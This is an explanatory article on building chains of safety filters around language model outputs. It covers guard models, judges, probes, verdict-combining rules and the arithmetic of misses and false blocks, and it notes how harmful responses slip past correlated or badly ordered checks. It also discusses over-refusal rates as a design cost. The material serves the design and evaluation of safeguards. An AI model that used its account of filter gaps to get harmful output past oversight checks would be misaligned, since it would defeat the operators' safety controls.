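# Chain-of-responsibility filtering for language model outputs

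## Handlers that process or forward, and filters around a language model

In the chain-of-responsibility pattern of object-oriented software design, a program sends a request along a line of components called handlers, and each handler either deals with the request or forwards it to the next. *Design Patterns* (1994), by Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides, describes it as one of twenty-three reusable solutions to common programming problems. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now pass responses through a similar line of automatic checks before they reach the user, and a check that finds something harmful can stop the response. Programmers can build both with nearly the same code, but forwarding means something different in the two cases, and many of the ways a line of safety checks can fail follow from that difference.

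### The pattern of 1994

The chain-of-responsibility pattern is useful when several parts of a program could handle a request and the sender can't tell in advance which one should. Tarr's *The Chain of Responsibility Pattern* uses the textbook example of context-sensitive help. When a user asks for help on a button, the program shows the button's own help text or, if there is none, the help text of the dialogue box around it. If neither has any, the application shows a general page. If the button's code named all of these places, nobody could move the button to another window without rewriting that code.

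So every handler offers the same method, holds a link to the next handler, and follows one rule:

```
class Handler:
    next                            # the following handler, or nothing

    handle(request):
        if this handler can deal with the request:
            deal with it            # the chain stops here
        else if next exists:
            next.handle(request)    # forward it
        else:
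            ...                     # end of the chain, still unhandled
```

Another of Tarr's examples is purchase approval, where the amount determines who can sign. Say a supervisor may approve up to $500, a department head up to $10,000 and a director up to $1 million. The supervisor forwards a $3,000 request to the department head, who approves it, so it never reaches the director. If the company later raises the supervisor's limit or adds another manager in the middle, the code that submits purchase requests doesn't change. Software designers call this loose coupling. The sender holds a reference only to the first handler, each handler holds a reference only to its successor, and the program can rearrange the chain while it runs.

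The basic pattern does not guarantee that any handler will answer a request. A request for $2 million would pass all three managers and, in Tarr's phrase, "fall off the end of the chain". The pattern does not specify what happens next. In a help system, the user merely sees no help text, but the same gap can matter much more in a safety system. A common precaution is to end the chain with a handler that accepts any request.

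The chain can also be slow, which Tarr illustrates with Java's first window toolkit. The toolkit passed every mouse event up through the nested components on the screen until one handled it. Programs ignore most mouse movements, so most events went through every component without being handled, and the interface slowed noticeably. Java 1.1 switched to a design in which components register to receive particular events. The chain is least efficient when few requests concern any handler, which is normal for a safety filter because most of what people ask a chatbot is harmless.

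### Chains in which several handlers act

On a strict reading of *Design Patterns* (1994), exactly one handler acts on a request, but programmers applied the pattern more loosely from early on. Alpert, Brown and Woolf (1997), in *Chain of Responsibility*, a draft chapter on patterns in the Smalltalk language, pointed out that the book implies a handler either handles a request completely or passes it on untouched, whereas Smalltalk programmers commonly had a handler do some of the work and also forward the request. In one of their examples, a screen component adjusts the coordinates being calculated and also consults its container. Similarly, a Python logger by default passes an event to its own handlers and to those of the loggers above it in the hierarchy, so a single error message may reach both a file and a screen.

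Once every component acts, the chain closely resembles another pattern from the same book, the decorator, in which each object wraps the next and adds something. Web programming uses a pattern related to both, the intercepting filter. Oracle's *Core J2EE Patterns* introduces this pattern with tests that a request must pass before a web application processes it, such as whether the client has logged in and whether the request comes from a trusted network. If a request fails a test, it goes no further. The filters sit in front of the application and can work on outgoing responses as well as incoming requests. Developers can add or remove a filter without changing the application's code.

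Jakarta EE's *Interface Filter*, the standard programming interface for such filters, keeps the 1994 pattern's choice between stopping a request and forwarding it, but a filter stops a request to block it rather than to process it. Each filter examines the request, may alter it, and then either calls the next element in the chain or blocks the request by not calling it. *ASP.NET Core Middleware*, by Anderson and Smith, describes the same arrangement in Microsoft's web framework, where components called middleware choose whether to pass a request on and can work both before and after the next component runs.

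Filters for language models follow the same arrangement as web filters, in which a request succeeds when every filter passes it on and it reaches the page at the end. A filter that stops the request permanently has usually refused it. In a chain of managers, by contrast, a purchase request succeeds when one of them handles it.

### Where the checks sit and what they are

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Filters are a separate layer on top of that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the difference as classifiers superimposed on the same model.

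A classifier here is a program that sorts text, or some other trace of the model's work, into harmful and harmless. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), reduce every such check to one function. It takes some content and returns *allow* or *block*, and on *block* a stock refusal replaces the answer. The content can be the prompt before it reaches the model, the model's internal state while it is working, or the finished response. Blocking a prompt avoids generating an answer, but the check has to predict what that answer would have been. Checking the response uses the actual text but makes the user wait for it.

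The simplest check is a rule, such as a list of banned phrases or a pattern that matches phone numbers and e-mail addresses. Rules are fast, and a developer can see exactly why one fired. But they easily miss text they should catch and flag text they shouldn't. In the experiments of *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a keyword rule for counting the model's refusals also counted its answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. Some tools in this family edit text instead of stopping it. For example, *guardscope* (2026) lists Presidio, which detects and redacts sensitive content. Such a stage does part of the work and forwards the rest, much as the Smalltalk programmers did.

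A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses against a safety policy. Llama Guard, probably the best-known, sorts both into hazard categories. Guard models can be used with any chatbot, even one a developer can reach only over the internet, but as *Undercurrent* (2026) notes, they take only text as input.

A judge is a general chat model that does a similar job without the special training, following an instruction to give a safety verdict. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares four designs for checking what AI agents tell their users, including a purpose-trained classifier. Its developers chose a general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, because it offered the best balance of speed, simple deployment and performance across many different agents. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, turned to judges after adversarial testing exposed problems that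 they did not believe better prompting could fix. Their design note, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares making a separate model call for each check with making one call that covers everything. Separate calls are more transparent and flexible, but they take longer and cost more. Wang and colleagues group guard models and judges together and find that both need far more computation than rules or small classifiers.

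Probes avoid most of that cost because they reuse work the model has already done. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, start from the simplest version and then refine it:

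*p* = σ(*w* · ψ + *b*)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is the list of the probe's learned weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a learned constant. The function σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the result *p* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation, but only someone with access to the internals of the running model can read the activations it needs. OpenAI uses classifiers of this sort with two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, where they can interrupt an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it.

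These kinds of check are often combined. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) includes both independent filters on prompts and responses and monitoring of internal signals in its minimal standard, arguing that obfuscated or indirect wording often defeats a filter that reads only text. Each check, whether a rule, guard model, judge or probe, is then one stage of a chain. It receives a response, or some trace of one, and returns a verdict.

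### Thresholds, misses and false blocks

A rule either matches or does not, but a probe or trained classifier produces a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the stage blocks a request or response. The stage can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A miss is a harmful response that gets through, and the miss rate is the share of harmful responses that get through. A false block is a harmless request or response that the stage blocks.

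Suppose 20 responses in a batch of 1,000 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.5, a stage might catch 18 of the 20 and also block 30 harmless responses. At 0.9, it might catch 12 and block only 2 harmless ones. Raising the threshold in this example increases the miss rate from 10% to 40% and reduces the share of harmless responses blocked from about 3% to 0.2%. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

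Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold according to what happened when it flagged an exchange. Where a flag led to a refusal, they set the threshold so that 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, would be refused. Most of those exchanges are presumably harmless, so the figure is a rough stand-in for the false-block rate. Where a flag only sent the exchange to a classifier that used more compute, they set the threshold to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets, and accepted many more false alarms. Anthropic's previous system refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the things that limited its use. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that rate would mean 3,800 refusals daily. OpenAI acknowledges that the GPT-5.6 safeguards can create friction for harmless users,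 and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

A stage can also have two thresholds. Jev, the filter in the study with the pineapples, scores each prompt for harmfulness. It rejects a prompt outright if the score is above the upper threshold. If the score is between the two thresholds, the model answers and Jev then checks the answer.

The same study shows why it matters whether the filter or the model refused a prompt. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, a test set for excessive caution, the filter blocked 24 at the input and the model refused another three. A user would have seen 27 refusals without knowing which component caused each, but retuning the filter could fix only the 24 input blocks. The distinction also matters for missed attacks. Wang and colleagues separate the share of attacks that get past the guardrail from the share that get past it and also draw a harmful answer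 from the model. The second share can be low even when the filter is poor, because the model itself refuses attacks that the filter misses.

### Two meanings of forwarding

In *Chain of Responsibility for LLM Response Handling*, Vilotijević applies the 1994 pattern, in its original sense, to a language model's responses while building a programming library. One handler takes structured data, another takes requests to run a tool, another plain text, and another empty responses. The handler for tool requests forwards plain text because of its type, without evaluating its quality. There is little room for error, since a response's type is usually clear from its format.

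LangChain4j, a Java toolkit for applications that use language models, has a feature called *Guardrails* that lets developers run a series of checks on a model's output. The checks share a common interface, and each returns an outcome. If a check returns "success", meaning that the output is valid, the toolkit runs the next check, and when the last one passes, it returns the output to the caller. The code is structured like Vilotijević's, with one component calling for the next. However, a component in his chain forwards what it is not responsible for handling, whereas a guardrail passes the output on when it finds nothing wrong.

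A filter can be wrong to forward a response. If a guard model forwards instructions for making a poison, it has missed them, and the user receives them if the remaining stages miss them too. A supervisor who forwards a $3,000 purchase to the department head has made no such mistake. Web filters also forward whatever they don't stop, but many of their tests, such as whether a client has logged in, have definite answers that a program can look up. Whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous is a matter of judgement, and a classifier's score is an estimate. The known failure of the 1994 pattern is that a request can reach the end of the chain without any handler taking it, but reaching the end is normal in a safety chain that lets through whatever no stage has stopped. Harmful responses that every stage misses reach the user in the same way.

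## What a stage is allowed to decide

A web filter can only call the next element or not call it. Designs for language models usually give a stage more options. The names vary, but nearly every verdict is one of six. The six differ mainly in whether they are final, meaning that nothing later in the chain can change the outcome.

| Verdict | What the chain does | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | sends the response to the user and skips the remaining stages | yes |
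| Block | withholds the response, usually with a stock refusal in its place | yes |
| Forward | hands the response to the next stage | no |
| Rewrite | changes the text and hands on the new version | no |
| Retry | discards the response and asks the model for another | for this response, but not for the user's request |
| Send to a person | holds the response until someone decides | no, if someone is there to decide |

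The last stage has nowhere to forward a response, so the chain needs an end-of-chain default, a rule for responses on which no stage has made a final decision. The managers in the purchasing example had no such rule, so nobody answered the $2 million request.

Retries need a limit, and the designer has to choose what happens when it is reached. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts rule-based checks in front of the actions that AI agents propose. A check can pass an action, block it, or return feedback such as the name of a missing parameter. The agent then revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of times. After that, the check blocks the action permanently and alerts a person.

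### Veto chains and early-release chains

In the two simplest arrangements, every stage can make one kind of final decision, either to block a response or to release it. In a veto chain, any stage can block a response, and the chain releases it only if every stage lets it through. In an early-release chain, a stage can release a response without later stages seeing it. In the simplest version, any stage can do this, and the chain blocks any response that no stage releases.

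Write *A*₁ for the set of responses that the first stage would accept, and likewise *A*₂ and *A*₃. With three stages, the chains release these sets:

veto chain: *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *A*₃ (responses that all three accept)

early-release chain: *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ *A*₃ (responses that at least one accepts)

If each stage can only block an output or pass it on unchanged, adding a stage can only shrink the set of released outputs and enlarge the set of blocked ones. Reordering the stages changes neither set, but it can change how many stages have to run.

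*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a guard as sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, by blocking everything or passing everything. A veto chain is sound if at least one stage is sound, but it is only guaranteed to be permissive if every stage is. An early-release chain is permissive if at least one stage is permissive, but it is only guaranteed to be sound if every stage is.

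Suppose an online hardware shop checks its chatbot's responses with a pattern matcher for personal data, then a guard model, then a judge prompted with the shop's policies. The middle columns below give the verdict each stage would return if it ran.

| Response | Matcher | Guard model | Judge | Veto chain | Early-release chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delivery takes three days" | accept | accept | accept | releases after three checks | releases at the matcher |
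| The shop's own helpline number | reject | accept | accept | blocks at the matcher | releases at the guard model |
| How to make a toxic gas from two cleaning products | accept | reject | reject | blocks at the guard model | releases at the matcher |
| The same instructions plus a customer's phone number | reject | reject | reject | blocks at the matcher | blocks after three checks |

The chains give different results on the two middle responses, and each chain handles one of them correctly. The matcher wrongly flags the helpline number as personal data. That error is final in the veto chain, but the guard model corrects it in the early-release chain. The early-release chain releases the dangerous instructions in the toxic gas response because they contain no phone number.

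The matcher worked correctly here, since it checked for personal data and there was none. The mistake was to treat that result as permission to release the response. If the matcher could only reject or forward, the instructions would continue to the guard model and the judge. Neither would release them, and the end-of-chain default would block them. So a stage should be able to release a response only if it checks for everything that could be wrong with it. A phone-number matcher can safely be allowed to reject responses, though it will block some wrongly, but it should never be able to release one.

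### Access policies, logins and firewalls

XACML 3.0, an OASIS standard, is a language for writing access-control policies. A rule in an XACML policy can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (the rule does not concern the request) or Indeterminate (an error occurred). A combining algorithm then turns the results of all the rules into one decision.

- *Deny-overrides*: one Deny is enough to refuse the request, however many rules permit it.
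- *Permit-overrides*: one Permit is enough to grant it.
- *First-applicable*: the program takes the rules in their listed order, and the first one to return Permit or Deny decides.

If every stage either accepts or rejects, deny-overrides gives a veto chain and permit-overrides gives an early-release chain. The rules can run in any order under either one. Under first-applicable, the order is part of the policy because swapping two rules can change who gets access.

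The shop's matcher needed a result like NotApplicable, which reports no objection without granting permission. But if every rule returns NotApplicable, so does the whole policy, and the request still has no answer. OASIS therefore defines two more algorithms, permit-unless-deny and deny-unless-permit, that always return Permit or Deny. A filter chain that passes any output that no stage has blocked uses permit-unless-deny. Because an error is not a Deny, this algorithm also returns Permit when a rule fails with an error.

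Newer systems for controlling AI agents use the same logic. *Tether* (2026) defines deny-overrides for the actions of an agent and makes the default an explicit part of the policy:

```
decision =  deny     if any matching rule denies the action
            allow    if at least one matching rule allows it and none denies it
            d0       if no rule matches
```

Here `d0` is the end-of-chain default, which the policy writer has to choose. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a similar system for companies' agents, sends unmatched actions to review. It is also meant to give the same result regardless of rule order, so that a permissive rule near the top can't cancel a prohibition further down.

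Login software lets an administrator mix vetoes and early releases in one chain. On Linux, a program that logs people in runs a stack of Pluggable Authentication Modules, or PAM. One module might check a password and another a fingerprint. Each module reports how its check went, and a control word beside it in the configuration file determines what happens next. Linux-PAM's *pam.conf(5)* defines four basic ones:

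- *requisite*: a failure ends the attempt immediately.
- *required*: a failure also means that the attempt will fail, but the remaining modules run first.
- *sufficient*: a success grants access immediately, provided no earlier required module has failed. A failure has no effect.
- *optional*: the result counts only if this is the only module in the stack.

A requisite or required module can block a request, while a sufficient module can approve it early. One word in the configuration file determines which power a module has, but the module's position also matters. Oracle explains in its guide to PAM on Solaris that when a sufficient module succeeds, PAM skips the rest of the stack, even modules flagged as required. If the hardware shop put its judge first and marked it sufficient, a required matcher behind it would never check a response that the judge had accepted.

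Modules keep running after a required one has failed because stopping early can reveal information. The Linux-PAM manual mentions that if a requisite module exits immediately, an attacker might learn which accounts exist on a system.

Firewalls use ordered lists of rules. In iptables, the Linux packet filter, a rule can accept or drop the packets that match it, and both verdicts are final. A packet that doesn't match goes on to the next rule. If it reaches the end of a built-in chain, the chain's policy applies, which must be either ACCEPT or DROP, according to *iptables(8)* in the Linux manual pages. In OpenBSD's packet filter, the last matching rule applies unless an earlier matching rule is marked "quick", which makes that earlier rule final, according to OpenBSD's *pf.conf(5)*. If a list first blocks mail traffic and then passes everything, mail stays blocked under the Linux convention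 but gets through under the OpenBSD one.

Ordered lists make it easy to write an exception that is too broad. Suppose the shop fixes its helpline problem with a new first rule that releases any response containing the helpline number. That release is final, so the chatbot can now send out the toxic-gas instructions as long as it includes the number. Removing the helpline number from what the matcher looks for would be safer, because the matcher would then forward the response and the guard model would still check it.

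### Verdicts in designs for language models

The output checks in LangChain4j form a veto chain, since no check can release a response while other checks remain. The two main ways a check can reject a response are "failure" and "fatal". A "failure" rejects the response but lets the remaining checks run, so that the developer gets a full list of problems. A "fatal" result stops the chain at once. The two results are close to PAM's "required" and "requisite", respectively.

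A LangChain4j check can also trigger another response, either with the same prompt or with an extra message added. The default limit is two attempts, including the original. If the new response passes the check, the toolkit runs the whole chain again, because the earlier checks have run only on the old text.

Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026) records the design of a similar chain for nr-llm, an extension to the TYPO3 content management system. The company wanted a check to return more than a yes or no, and chose five verdicts:

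- ALLOW passes the response on.
- REDACT rewrites it and continues, so a later check can still refuse it.
- RETRY asks the model again, once, and screens the new response.
- REQUIRE_APPROVAL stops the response with an error that an application can route to a human reviewer.
- DENY stops it with a different error.

Despite its name, an ALLOW verdict only forwards the output to the next stage and does not release it by itself. A developer used to iptables, where ACCEPT skips the remaining rules in the chain, could easily misread it.

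Netresearch had to correct its decision about where to place the checks a day after recording it. The checks originally sat outside all the other layers that handle a response, including one that stored responses for 24 hours. If the model repeated a password, the user saw a redacted version, but the stored copy still contained the password. Blocking or rewriting a response protects only the copies made afterward, so the company moved the checks inside the storage layers.

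Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* combines a language model with fixed rules that can only make the model's decision stricter. Temporal, whose software runs multi-step processes, wrote the recipe for moderating text that users submit, though the same code could check a model's responses. The model first labels a text "safe", "review" or "block". Simple rules then check for banned keywords, phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and a match can raise the label to "block".

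In the worked example, someone praises a product and invites readers to write to an e-mail address for a special deal. The model labels the text "safe", with the reasoning that it is promotional but harmless. The e-mail rule changes the label to "block", and the program keeps the model's reasoning next to the rule's so that an auditor can see both. Temporal justifies the rules by pointing out that an attacker can manipulate a language model and that the model can also be wrong. Someone who tricks the model into answering "safe" still can't get an e-mail address past the rule, but if no rule matches, the manipulated label stands.

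A veto chain with more than two labels ranks them by strictness and takes the strictest one that any stage returns. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) calls this a fail-safe union and traces it to deny-overrides. In its example, a bank screens payments with rules and a model, each of which can return release, hold or block. The rules cover transfer limits, and the model can evaluate a suspicious message such as "the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back". The bank takes the strictest answer because a majority vote could let one source's lenient answer outweigh another's warning.

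Handschuh and colleagues quote results from a hackathon entry for handling invoices. The model alone paid 178 of 300 invoices that it shouldn't have paid. The union of the model and code checks paid none, though it paid 29 of 600 on an earlier blind set. They recommend the pattern only where excessive caution does much less harm than excessive leniency, and where a person or a later step follows up on cautious outcomes. They advise against it where strictness does harm, as when a system withholds an emergency call. A chatbot that refuses to give first-aid advice is a similar case.

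In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) rank four verdicts for the actions and messages of AI agents, from strictest to most lenient: block, ask the user for confirmation, let the event proceed but give the agent feedback, and allow. They point out that a fixed ranking gives the same result every time and needs no additional model to reconcile the verdicts.

The GOV.UK Chat team gave up some of that control for speed and lower cost. *Output guardrails* records that they chose a single call to GPT-4o, with one prompt that merged the separate checks, because it had tested well for accuracy and they had a deadline for a live pilot. They noted that this reduced transparency and that such a complex prompt might fail. When several checks share a prompt, the model also combines their results, and no code guarantees that one violation outweighs everything else. The team left the order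 and relative importance of the checks for later. They also decided to show users the same general message whichever check an answer had failed.

### What "review" counts as

Several of these designs let a stage send a suspicious response to a person instead of blocking it. This is a form of escalation, which can also mean passing the response to a stage that uses more compute. Escalating a harmful response neither releases nor blocks it, so anyone measuring the stage has to decide whether escalation counts as a success.

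*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) shows how much the verdicts available to a stage can matter. The study tested a set of 174 rules and four judges on actions proposed by AI agents, such as shell commands. Each rule or judge could return allow, warn, block or review. On the 560 actions that should have been blocked, one judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, returned "review" 47 times. The other judges did so 2, 12 and 17 times, and the rules 3 times.

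Yang counted "review" as a catch under the lenient definition, because the action did not go ahead, and as a miss under the strict one, because nothing stopped the action for good. By the lenient count, the GPT-5.5 judge missed 8 of the 560 harmful actions, while the next-best judges missed 59. By the strict count, it missed 55 and the next-best judge missed 61, so its large lead nearly disappeared.

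Yang lists this as one of five conclusions that the choice of definition reversed. In each case, the lenient count favoured the judge that escalated most. Another conclusion concerned the value of adding that judge to the other three. It seemed to catch 21 harmful actions that the others had all missed, but 8 of those verdicts were "review". The remaining three concern how far the judges' misses overlap and how pairs of judges compare with a judge plus rules. "Reversed" is a strong word for some of these, since a judge that adds 13 catches instead of 21 is less valuable but still useful.

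Yang could not determine which count is right, because that depends on whether a person actually handles the escalated cases, and the study had no data on that. The software doesn't guarantee a reviewer either. In nr-llm, REQUIRE_APPROVAL raises an error, so the response stays blocked unless the application has somewhere to send it. Temporal's recipe mentions a human approval step only as a possible extension, and its "review" is a label that another program may act on or ignore. Even with a reviewer, a user in a live chat is unlikely to wait an hour for an answer, so for that user "review" is much the same as a block.

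## How misses and false blocks add up along a chain

A veto chain can do no better than its weakest stage at avoiding false blocks, but it can do better than its weakest stage at avoiding misses. The reverse is true of an early-release chain. Both results can be shown using only each stage's miss rate and false-block rate.

Suppose a judge, a guard model and a keyword filter all look for the same kinds of harm, with these invented error rates:

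| Stage | Misses (share of harmful responses) | False blocks (share of harmless responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 10% | 1% |
| Guard model | 20% | 2% |
| Keyword filter | 40% | 5% |

### If the stages err independently

In a veto chain, a harmful response reaches the user only if all three stages miss it. Out of 1,000 harmful responses, the judge misses 100. If the stages' errors are independent, the guard model misses 20% of those 100, leaving 20, and the keyword filter misses 40% of those 20, leaving 8. The chain's miss rate is therefore 0.8%, compared with 10% for the judge, its best stage.

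A harmless response must also pass all three stages. The judge lets through 99% of harmless responses, the guard model 98% of those, and the filter 95% of what remains. The whole chain therefore lets through 92.2% and falsely blocks 7.8%, more than any single stage does.

For any number of independent stages with miss rates *m*₁, *m*₂, … and false-block rates *f*₁, *f*₂, …, a veto chain has

miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

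false-block rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ)

The first line is the product rule. In an early-release chain the two formulas change places. One stage's mistake is now enough to let a harmful response out, while a harmless response stays blocked only if every stage rejects it:

miss rate = 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) … (1 − *m*ₙ)

false-block rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ

With the same three stages, the early-release chain misses 56.8% of harmful responses and falsely blocks 0.001% of harmless ones, or one in 100,000. The judge alone would catch twice as many harmful responses.

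The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz used the same formulas for organisations in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). If one reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, the probability of approval is *p*² when two reviewers must both approve it and *p*(2 − *p*) when either can approve it alone. The first arrangement, a hierarchy, rejects more good projects, and the second accepts more bad ones.

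People who stack safeguards usually assume the product rule, which Yang calls the multiplication argument. In Yang's tests on the actions of AI agents, the rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have stopped and one judge missed 10.5%, so by the product rule the two together should miss about 1.4%. The prediction was close for that pair, but not for pairs of judges, which missed many of the same actions.

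### Bounds that hold without independence

The chain's miss rate always equals the judge's miss rate, times the share of the judge's misses that the guard model also misses, times the share of those that the filter misses too. Assuming independence means using the guard model's and filter's overall miss rates of 20% and 40% for these shares. But the responses that get past the judge may be the difficult ones. If the guard model misses 60% of them and the filter misses 80% of what is left, the chain misses 4.8%, six times the 0.8% calculated under independence.

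Those shares are often unknown, but the individual rates still limit the result. A veto chain can miss only responses that the judge has missed, so it can't miss more than 10%. It falsely blocks everything that the keyword filter falsely blocks, so its false-block rate is at least 5%. And every false block by the chain is a false block by at least one stage, so the total can't exceed 1% + 2% + 5% = 8%. In general:

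veto chain: miss rate ≤ smallest *m*ᵢ, and largest *f*ᵢ ≤ false-block rate ≤ *f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ

early-release chain: largest *m*ᵢ ≤ miss rate ≤ *m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ, and false-block rate ≤ smallest *f*ᵢ

| | If independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Veto chain: misses | 0.8% | 0% to 10% |
| Veto chain: false blocks | 7.8% | 5% to 8% |
| Early-release chain: misses | 56.8% | 40% to 70% |
| Early-release chain: false blocks | 0.001% | 0% to 1% |

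Either end of each range is possible. If the guard model and the filter both miss everything that the judge misses, the veto chain misses the full 10%, and the two extra stages add only false blocks. If no harmful response gets past all three stages, the chain misses none.

The independence assumption therefore has little effect on the estimated false-block rate of a veto chain, but a large effect on its estimated miss rate. The false-block estimate of 7.8% can be too high by less than 3 percentage points, while the miss estimate of 0.8%, which people quote when they argue for adding stages, can be too low by a factor of more than twelve.

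For two stages, a single number is enough to describe the overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of seven safeguards against jailbreaks, use the correlation ρ between the stages' misses:

joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √( *m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂) )

For the judge and the guard model, this works out to 2% + 12% × ρ. With no correlation, the pair misses 2%. A modest correlation of 0.3 nearly triples that, to 5.6%. At the highest possible correlation here, about 0.67, the guard model misses everything the judge misses, so the pair is no better than the judge alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second stage can still help when the correlation is positive. At 5.6%, the guard model still removes almost half of the judge's misses.

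### Series and parallel systems

Reliability engineers call the two halves of this arithmetic series and parallel systems. A series system works only if all its parts work, so it is at most as reliable as its worst part. Lecture notes from Auburn University give the example of a car's four tyres, each with a 99.5% chance of surviving a 500-mile trip. If the tyres fail independently, the chance that all four survive is 0.995⁴, or about 98%. A parallel system fails only if all its parts fail, so it is at least as reliable as its best part.

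ReliaSoft's *System Analysis Reference* connects the weakest-link saying with series systems, in which the least reliable component has the largest effect. The saying slightly overstates their reliability, because the whole system can be less reliable than its weakest component. In ReliaSoft's example, three subsystems have reliabilities of 99.5%, 98.7% and 97.3%. If they fail independently, the whole system is 95.6% reliable.

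A veto chain is a parallel system for catching harmful responses, even though its stages run one after another, because any stage can block a response. It is a series system for letting harmless responses through, because every stage must pass them. Adding a poor stage therefore can't make a veto chain miss more harmful responses, but it can easily make the chain block more harmless ones. In an early-release chain, a poor stage lets more harmful responses through instead.

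Industrial shutdown systems involve the same choice. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes two controllers with outputs wired in series, so that either can shut down the process by cutting the current. A necessary shutdown is missed only if both controllers fail dangerously, but false trips are more frequent. Engineers call this arrangement one-out-of-two, and it corresponds to a two-stage veto chain. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* compares it with two-out-of-two, in which both controllers have to call for a shutdown. A single faulty controller then can't stop the plant by mistake, but the risk of a dangerous failure is about twice that of a single controller. This follows from the early-release formula, because 1 − (1 − *p*)² is close to 2*p* when *p* is small.

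The judge, guard model and filter could also vote, with two rejections needed to block a response, which falls between requiring one rejection and requiring all three. Assuming independence, the vote would miss 12.4% of harmful responses and falsely block 0.17% of harmless ones. It would miss slightly more than the judge alone, but falsely block about a sixth as many. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, an operations research paper, treats relay circuits and juries as versions of this problem and derives conditions under which an "at least *k* out of *n*" rule minimises errors. A vote can need more computation than a veto chain because one rejection isn't enough to block a response.

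### One million responses, 100 of them harmful

The veto chain's false-block rate of 7.8% and miss rate of 0.8% apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose a service produces one million responses, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 harmless. If the stages are independent, the chain catches 99 of the harmful responses and blocks about 78,300 harmless ones, or roughly 790 false blocks for every harmful response caught.

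The chain would look much better on a typical test set. If half of the test responses were harmful, about 93% of the responses it blocked would be harmful, compared with 0.13% of those it blocked from the million responses. This gap comes entirely from the share of harmful responses, since the stages and their error rates are the same in both cases.

The damage also grows with each stage:

| Stages in the veto chain | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses blocked | Extra false blocks per extra catch |
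|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90 | 10,000 | 110 |
| Judge and guard model | 98 | 29,800 | 2,500 |
| Judge, guard model and keyword filter | 99.2 | 78,300 | 40,000 |

On its own, the keyword filter would catch 60 harmful responses and block 50,000 harmless ones, or about 830 for each catch. It does far worse behind the other two stages, the judge and the guard model, because they would stop about 59 of those 60 harmful responses anyway but let through about 48,500 of the 50,000 harmless ones.

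Whether the filter is worth having depends on how bad a harmful response is. Annoying 40,000 users may be acceptable if it blocks instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, but clearly not if it only blocks mild profanity. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* weights each kind of decision by how common good and bad projects are and by what each gains or loses. The same method can compare the two chains. The early-release chain blocks only 10 harmless responses in the million, but it releases 57 harmful ones, while the veto chain releases about one. The veto chain is the better choice only if releasing a harmful response is more than about 1,400 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

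Companies aim for far fewer false blocks than this example produces. Its rate is about twenty times the 0.38% of real traffic that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused. A veto chain's false-block rate can't exceed the sum of its stages' own rates, however much the stages overlap. Designers can therefore keep the chain's rate to no more than 0.1% by keeping that sum within 0.1%, for instance by allowing each of three stages 0.033%. But every stage then needs a higher threshold and misses more. Designers can also let an early stage escalate what it flags instead of blocking it, so that most of its false alarms never become false blocks.

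### The same calculation in a textbook

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example of the usual calculation. Users attack an insurance company's assistant with direct injections, which are messages written to override its instructions. The model refuses 60% of these attacks, a classifier on the input stops 70%, and a filter on the output stops 50%. The share that succeeds is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, down from 40% with the model alone. The two filters together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

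Darapaneni and colleagues say they chose the detection rates as illustrations, so none of these figures is a measurement. Their simulation of 2,000 requests of each type matched the formula to within 1.5 percentage points. This confirms the algebra, but it can't support the independence assumption, because the simulation is built on the same assumption.

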